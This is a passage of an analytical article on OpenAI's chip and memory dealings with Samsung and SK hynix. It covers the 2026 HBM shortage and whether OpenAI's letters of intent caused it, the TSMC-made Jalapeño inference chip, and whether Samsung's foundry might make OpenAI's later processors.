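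In the meantime, both Korean partners are building large data centres that are separate from the OpenAI project. Samsung SDS broke ground in November 2026 on a 60-megawatt centre in Gumi, in the same province as Pohang. It will serve Samsung affiliates and outside customers, according to *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (Nam, 2026). SK Telecom is building a centre in Ulsan with Amazon's cloud business. It should open in the second half of 2027, and Chey said its planned expansion was nearing 900 megawatts, according to *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (Lee, 2026).

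SK Telecom has found other AI partners. Song (송, 2026) reported in *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹* that the company agreed in July 2026 to pursue a gigawatt-scale project in Korea with Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and that Nvidia promised to support up to 2 gigawatts more. Kim Kyoung-hoon's explanation may be true, but the Korean firms settled plans with other companies in that time.

### The shortage of 2026

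The letters of intent still had no volumes or prices while other companies were securing memory for years ahead. In June 2026 Micron had long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion (Shilov, 2026). In July the Korean government announced five-year arrangements worth $950 billion at a summit in San Francisco. Samsung's $200 billion share was with the American chip company Broadcom and covered both memory and foundry work. SK's $750 billion share was with Nvidia and other companies and was all for memory.

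Gulf News' *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* (2026) described these agreements as deals. Kim Yong-beom said they amounted to long-term purchase contracts and that the Korean companies had secured firm advance orders. The agreements may be less binding than that, since Song describes the Broadcom one as a memorandum of understanding.

Altman was at the summit, but neither the government nor the press named OpenAI as a buyer. OpenAI could be among SK's unnamed customers, or it could get some of the memory indirectly, through Nvidia's GPUs or through Broadcom, its partner on a custom chip. Lee Jae-yong was due to meet Altman at OpenAI's headquarters the next day, and they were expected to discuss HBM and DRAM, among other subjects, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-yong and Altman Discuss AI Infrastructure Collaboration at OpenAI Headquarters*.

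By the end of October Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027. SK hynix said its production through 2029 was effectively accounted for, though Jie pointed out that this included both firm contracts and volumes still under negotiation. "Customers are requesting more than twice the volume we can supply," Kim Ki-tae, the company's head of HBM sales, told analysts.

The research firm TrendForce forecast that the average selling price of HBM would rise 121 percent in 2027. The forecast reflects both tight supply and a shift in sales toward the more expensive HBM4. If HBM4 cost twice as much as the older kind and its share of sales went from 20 to 80 percent, the average would rise by half without any change in the price of either. The forecast therefore does not mean that every stack will cost 121 percent more.

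Altman landed in Korea on the night of Friday 30 October 2026. The next day he met about 50 Samsung executives at a training centre in Yongin, had lunch in Seoul with Chey and executives from SK hynix and SK Telecom, and left in the afternoon. Samsung called its part a seminar on AI and management. Bloomberg described it as an effort to deepen cooperation on memory and AI infrastructure.

The guest list gives Bloomberg's version some support. Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip division, attended, and Altman brought Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice president of hardware, as TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported. Altman probably would not have brought Ho to a management seminar without discussing chips at all. But neither Samsung nor SK announced a new memory agreement, and neither side confirmed any discussion of prices or investment.

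Two days before the trip, a podcast released an interview in which Altman called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM was in personal computers. He said AI companies faced a "very supply-constrained environment" and predicted that each memory maker would earn about $100 billion in free cash flow in a year. In January 2024, newspapers wrote as if Samsung were courting OpenAI, but OpenAI now has the weaker bargaining position. An industry source told Jie that buyers "have less flexibility" in a shortage and that long-term relationships with the two suppliers mattered more.

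### Did the letters of intent cause the shortage?

The argument for blaming OpenAI for the shortage is roughly as follows. In one day, OpenAI announced plans with the two largest DRAM makers for a volume equal to 40 percent of world capacity. Samsung and SK hynix would have to move production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, leaving less for phones, computers and cars. Other buyers saw the headlines, feared for their own supply and rushed to order, so prices rose. The effect of the production change was still a forecast in October 2025, when industry sources told Maeil Business Newspaper that it could tighten the supply of mainstream DRAM, according to TrendForce.

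However, the same sources expected it to prolong "the current uptrend" in prices, so prices were already rising when Altman signed. The letters also didn't reserve any memory. They stated a hope for 2029, so they can't have used up wafers in 2026.

The effect on expectations is harder to dismiss. A phone maker reading in October 2025 that OpenAI had taken 40 percent of the world's DRAM could not tell how much of that was real, and ordering early was the safe response. Frightened buyers would sign long-term contracts like those of 2026, but so would buyers who simply needed a great deal of memory, so the contracts alone can't establish whether fear drove the orders.

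Later evidence suggests that real need drove the buying more than fear of OpenAI did. If fear had been the main cause, buying should have eased as a year passed without a firm order from OpenAI, but suppliers sold out further ahead. Microsoft said in late October 2026 that demand for its AI infrastructure exceeded its capacity, and in September OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it could not serve them, according to TechRadar. Uko (2026) reported in *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* that the industry groups that appealed to the administration in June 2026 blamed the memory consumption of AI data centres as a whole. Kim Ki-tae's "more than twice" probably overstates the need somewhat, since customers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need.

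Supply was also slow to respond. Chey told SK Group's conference in November 2025 that he was receiving "a flood of requests" for memory from companies. To meet them, he pointed to a fab in Cheongju that would reach full operation in 2026 and a cluster of four in Yongin that would start in 2027. Each Yongin fab would be equivalent to six Cheongju fabs. Their losses in 2023 presumably made SK hynix and Samsung reluctant to build sooner.

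The letters of intent probably led some customers to buy memory in late 2025 rather than later, but nobody has measured how much. The shortage would very likely have happened without them. OpenAI is more responsible for the shortage through its use of Nvidia's GPUs than through the letters, because each GPU uses up some of the HBM supply whether or not OpenAI ever signs a memory contract of its own.

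## OpenAI's own processors and Samsung as a possible manufacturer

A buyer of Nvidia's GPUs gets the processor, memory and packaging in one purchase. A company that wants a custom chip has to arrange each of these itself or pay a partner to do it, and Samsung could supply most of them. But OpenAI had no chip to manufacture when Altman toured Pyeongtaek. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a review of the company's first processor published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says design work began in mid-2024, months after the visit.

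### From a design to a working accelerator

Engineers first design the architecture, which determines what kinds of calculating units the chip will have and how data will travel between them and the memory. They then turn the architecture into a layout, which gives every transistor and wire a position. Companies new to chips usually hire a partner for much of this stage. The layout has to follow the rules of one foundry's manufacturing process, so engineers would have to redo much of a layout made for TSMC, and test it again, before Samsung could manufacture the chip.

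When the layout is ready, the designer sends it to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry takes months to make the first wafers. Engineers test sample chips from them and often send back a corrected layout. A packaging company then mounts the processor beside its stacks of HBM, and a hardware manufacturer builds the finished packages into boards and racks.

Samsung can design processors through its System LSI business, manufacture them in its foundry, make the HBM and package the processor and memory together. In *Lee Jae-yong Meets with Altman at OpenAI Headquarters*, an article for the Korean news site Edaily, Song (2026) gave this range as the reason Samsung counts as a key partner for OpenAI. A customer that bought everything from Samsung would not have to coordinate several suppliers or settle disputes between them over a faulty package, but it would have to use Samsung even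 for steps that a rival does better. Customers can also mix suppliers, with TSMC making the processor and Samsung the memory, as OpenAI seems to have done for its first chip.

### Samsung's foundry

In the third quarter of 2023, the latest period with published figures when Altman visited, TSMC took 57.9 percent of worldwide foundry sales and Samsung 12.4 percent, according to TrendForce estimates cited by Jo (2024) in *Will OpenAI, Korean chipmakers team up to take on Nvidia?* TrendForce's *Top 10 Foundries Experience 7.9% QoQ Growth in 3Q23* (2023) attributed the growth of Samsung's foundry at the time to cheaper 5G phone processors for the American chip designer Qualcomm, 5G modems, and display chips made on an old process, none of which were AI accelerators.

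Jo wrote that Samsung had developed "gate-all-around" transistors faster than its rivals. These leak less current because the part that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel on every side. Samsung still struggled to win big orders, even from Qualcomm, whose cheaper chips it was already making. Making OpenAI's processors would have helped fill Samsung's most expensive production lines. It would also have shown other customers that Samsung could make a large AI processor, which may have mattered more.

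Samsung's share of the foundry market has fallen sharply since then. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 5.9 percent, barely ahead of the 5.4 percent held by China's SMIC, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). TSMC had 72.5 percent. Samsung's foundry took in $3.26 billion that quarter, 12 percent less than in the third quarter of 2023, while TSMC's revenue rose from $17.25 billion to about $40.2 billion (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, Newtalk, 2026). If Samsung had kept its 2023 share, it would have taken in about $6.9 billion.

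### Altman's remark of March 2024

Seven weeks after the visit, Altman told Korean start-ups in San Francisco that he hoped Samsung and SK hynix would work with OpenAI. This committed him to very little. He was answering founders' questions during a surprise ten-minute appearance at the end of an event organised by a Korean ministry, where the audience would expect some kind words about Korean chipmakers.

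Altman also didn't distinguish between memory and processors in the remark. SK hynix could not have made an advanced processor for OpenAI, so memory is the only product he could have wanted from both companies. According to Daum News, he said at the same event that he would look for the quickest way to reach artificial general intelligence, with a partner or alone, and then decide whether to set up a separate chip team. He had not yet publicly committed OpenAI to designing a chip, let alone to having Samsung make it.

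### Broadcom and TSMC

On 29 October 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on its first chip with Broadcom and TSMC. According to its sources, as summarised in *OpenAI is creating its own in-house chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (Seipel, 2024), OpenAI had considered building its own foundries but put chip design first because of the cost and time needed to build factories. It had about 20 chip engineers, some of whom had worked on Google's tensor processing units. The team hoped to have the chip by 2026, though the date could change.

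OpenAI presented the resulting chip, called Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. It is an inference chip, meant for running finished models to answer users' queries and not for training new ones. OpenAI (2026) said it had designed the chip from scratch. Broadcom contributed the networking and the "silicon implementation" (roughly, turning the design into something a foundry can make), and the electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun testing the chips and planned to use them for customers' queries later in the year.

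The announcement did not name a foundry, but Reuters later reported that OpenAI had said at the time that TSMC would make the chip. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* also names TSMC and its 3-nanometre process, the generation before the newest one. The dates suggest that OpenAI settled on TSMC early. OpenAI said the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and Shan and colleagues dated the tape-out to November 2025, so design would have begun around February 2025, four months after Reuters' sources had named TSMC. (Shan and colleagues' figure of about 16 months starts with the hiring of the team.) Because a chip's layout depends closely on the foundry's process, Samsung had probably lost the chance to make this generation of the processor by the autumn of 2024.

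In its announcement, OpenAI gave no reason for choosing TSMC. TSMC already made Nvidia's GPUs, so it was presumably the safe choice for a new team in a hurry. Samsung's HBM would have been a weak reason to use its foundry, since OpenAI could buy the memory separately.

The chip's size and manufacturing process bear on whether OpenAI might want a second manufacturer. The main die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, is about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's new Rubin accelerator uses dies of similar size on the same TSMC process. So while trying to depend less on Nvidia, OpenAI is competing with it for the same production lines at TSMC, which says it can't meet demand.

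Jalapeño uses HBM4 memory, which Shan and colleagues thought Samsung "likely" provided. They gave the total bandwidth as 15.4 terabytes per second, at about 10 gigabits per second for each connection. A stack with 2,048 connections delivers about 2.56 terabytes per second, so each Jalapeño needs six stacks.

A rack of 128 chips and the rack of ordinary processors that controls it together need about 160 kilowatts. A gigawatt, the scale OpenAI says it is aiming for, would therefore run about 800,000 chips with 4.8 million stacks of HBM4, not counting the power needed for cooling. OpenAI is still far from that scale. Shan and colleagues gave 100 megawatts as the next goal and expected most of the planned output to come at the end of 2027. But even without any foundry work, Samsung could sell OpenAI a lot of memory for this chip.

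### Samsung comes back into the picture

Altman was due at Samsung's Suwon campus in June 2026, but he cancelled for what Song called personal reasons. The event was a talk about how Samsung could use AI in its business, and he was not known to be coming to discuss manufacturing, so the plan and its cancellation are weak evidence about whether Samsung will make OpenAI's processors.

Lee Jae-yong went to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco instead, on the morning of 25 July. OpenAI released a photograph of the two men but no agenda. Song reported that industry observers thought they had probably discussed HBM, server memory, foundry services and packaging, which are nearly everything Samsung's chip division sells. Asia Business Daily had expected the main subject to be Samsung's own use of generative AI. The meeting shows that the companies were talking at the highest level, but it is weak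 evidence that they discussed a foundry order.

OpenAI made its most direct statement on 9 September, at the Seoul press conference where Kim Kyoung-hoon, also known as Harrison Kim, explained the delay to the Korean data centres. KSL's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*, a Reuters report, quoted him as saying that one of the areas where OpenAI had made the most progress with Samsung was "our joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing". He did not elaborate. Samsung said it could not confirm information related to customers. This reveals little, because OpenAI could be a customer for memory, foundry work or both.

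Some headlines went well beyond this. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI*, presented a vague phrase as a manufacturing deal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* was more careful. It understood Kim to mean that Samsung's foundry would make at least some of OpenAI's processors, and inferred that OpenAI must need a huge number if it wanted two manufacturers. But it noted that OpenAI had not said whether Samsung would be a second manufacturer of Jalapeño or would work on a different chip.

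The Korean outlet MS Today warned that it was too early to conclude that Samsung had won a foundry order, since nobody had disclosed the manufacturer, process or volume. 张 relayed that warning in *OpenAI自研AI芯片再进一步！与三星合作扩大，或从HBM延伸至晶圆代工*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The article also cites Korean reports that Samsung supplies the HBM4 for Jalapeño, so Kim could have been talking partly about memory.

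Memory and foundry work also overlap more than they used to. The base die, the bottom layer of an HBM stack, is a logic chip that controls the memory above it. 蘇 reported that new base die orders were adding to Samsung's foundry revenue. If Jalapeño uses Samsung's HBM4, Samsung's foundry probably already makes a small part of the package, even though TSMC makes the processor.

"Next-generation chips" could also refer to chips that run AI inside a phone or other device rather than in a data centre. A few days before the press conference, Design And Reuse's *Samsung Teams Up with Arm to Develop 2nm On-Device AI Chip* described OpenAI as a rumoured customer for that project. The rumour would fit Kim's words about as well as a second source for Jalapeño would.

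OpenAI said in August that its second-generation chip was deep in development and that it was planning a third, according to 张, so Samsung can hardly be mass-producing either yet. But "research" would be an odd word for an ordinary sale of memory. Most likely, Samsung supplies memory for the current chip and is doing some development work with OpenAI on a later one, but has no foundry order yet. Altman brought his head of hardware to meet Samsung's executives at the end of October, but neither company has publicly confirmed a foundry order.

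### Whether Samsung would take the order

OpenAI has a better reason to use Samsung's foundry than it had in 2024. TSMC is short of capacity, and Broadcom's preliminary agreement with Samsung, reached in July 2026, covers foundry work as well as memory. Broadcom could have Samsung make an OpenAI chip without a separate announcement from OpenAI.

Anthropic has also held talks with Samsung's foundry about making a custom chip on its 2-nanometre process, according to reports by The Information and Yonhap that 张 cites. The talks were at an early stage and had not reached detailed design.

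Samsung may have less room for OpenAI's processors than its small market share suggests. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry that is running out*, reported that the foundry had little capacity left and that Samsung's two logic businesses, which design and make processors, were still losing money. A foundry can be nearly full and still unprofitable if its prices are too low or too many of its chips are faulty, though Samsung's losses may have other causes. 蘇 reported that Samsung raised prices on its advanced processes in the second quarter. Samsung would have welcomed almost any large order in 2024, but now it has to consider which orders are most profitable, and base dies for its own HBM may be among them.

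### Samsung as OpenAI's customer

Samsung has meanwhile started buying from OpenAI, signing an agreement in June 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for companies, and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Song wrote that this was reportedly OpenAI's largest supply contract with any global company. Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung had decided to give both products to all its employees. Kim called Samsung "one of the largest-scale deployments of ChatGPT globally" and said that staff in Korea and abroad used it for research and development, marketing and sales.

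OpenAI and Samsung now depend on each other somewhat, but not equally. Samsung said in June that workers in its phone, television and home appliance division could use Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as well as ChatGPT, according to KSL. Samsung could move its staff to Gemini or Claude with some inconvenience. OpenAI would find it much harder to replace Samsung's HBM while memory is so scarce. The ChatGPT contract gives Samsung's management a reason to keep meeting Altman, but it probably gives OpenAI little leverage over the price of memory.
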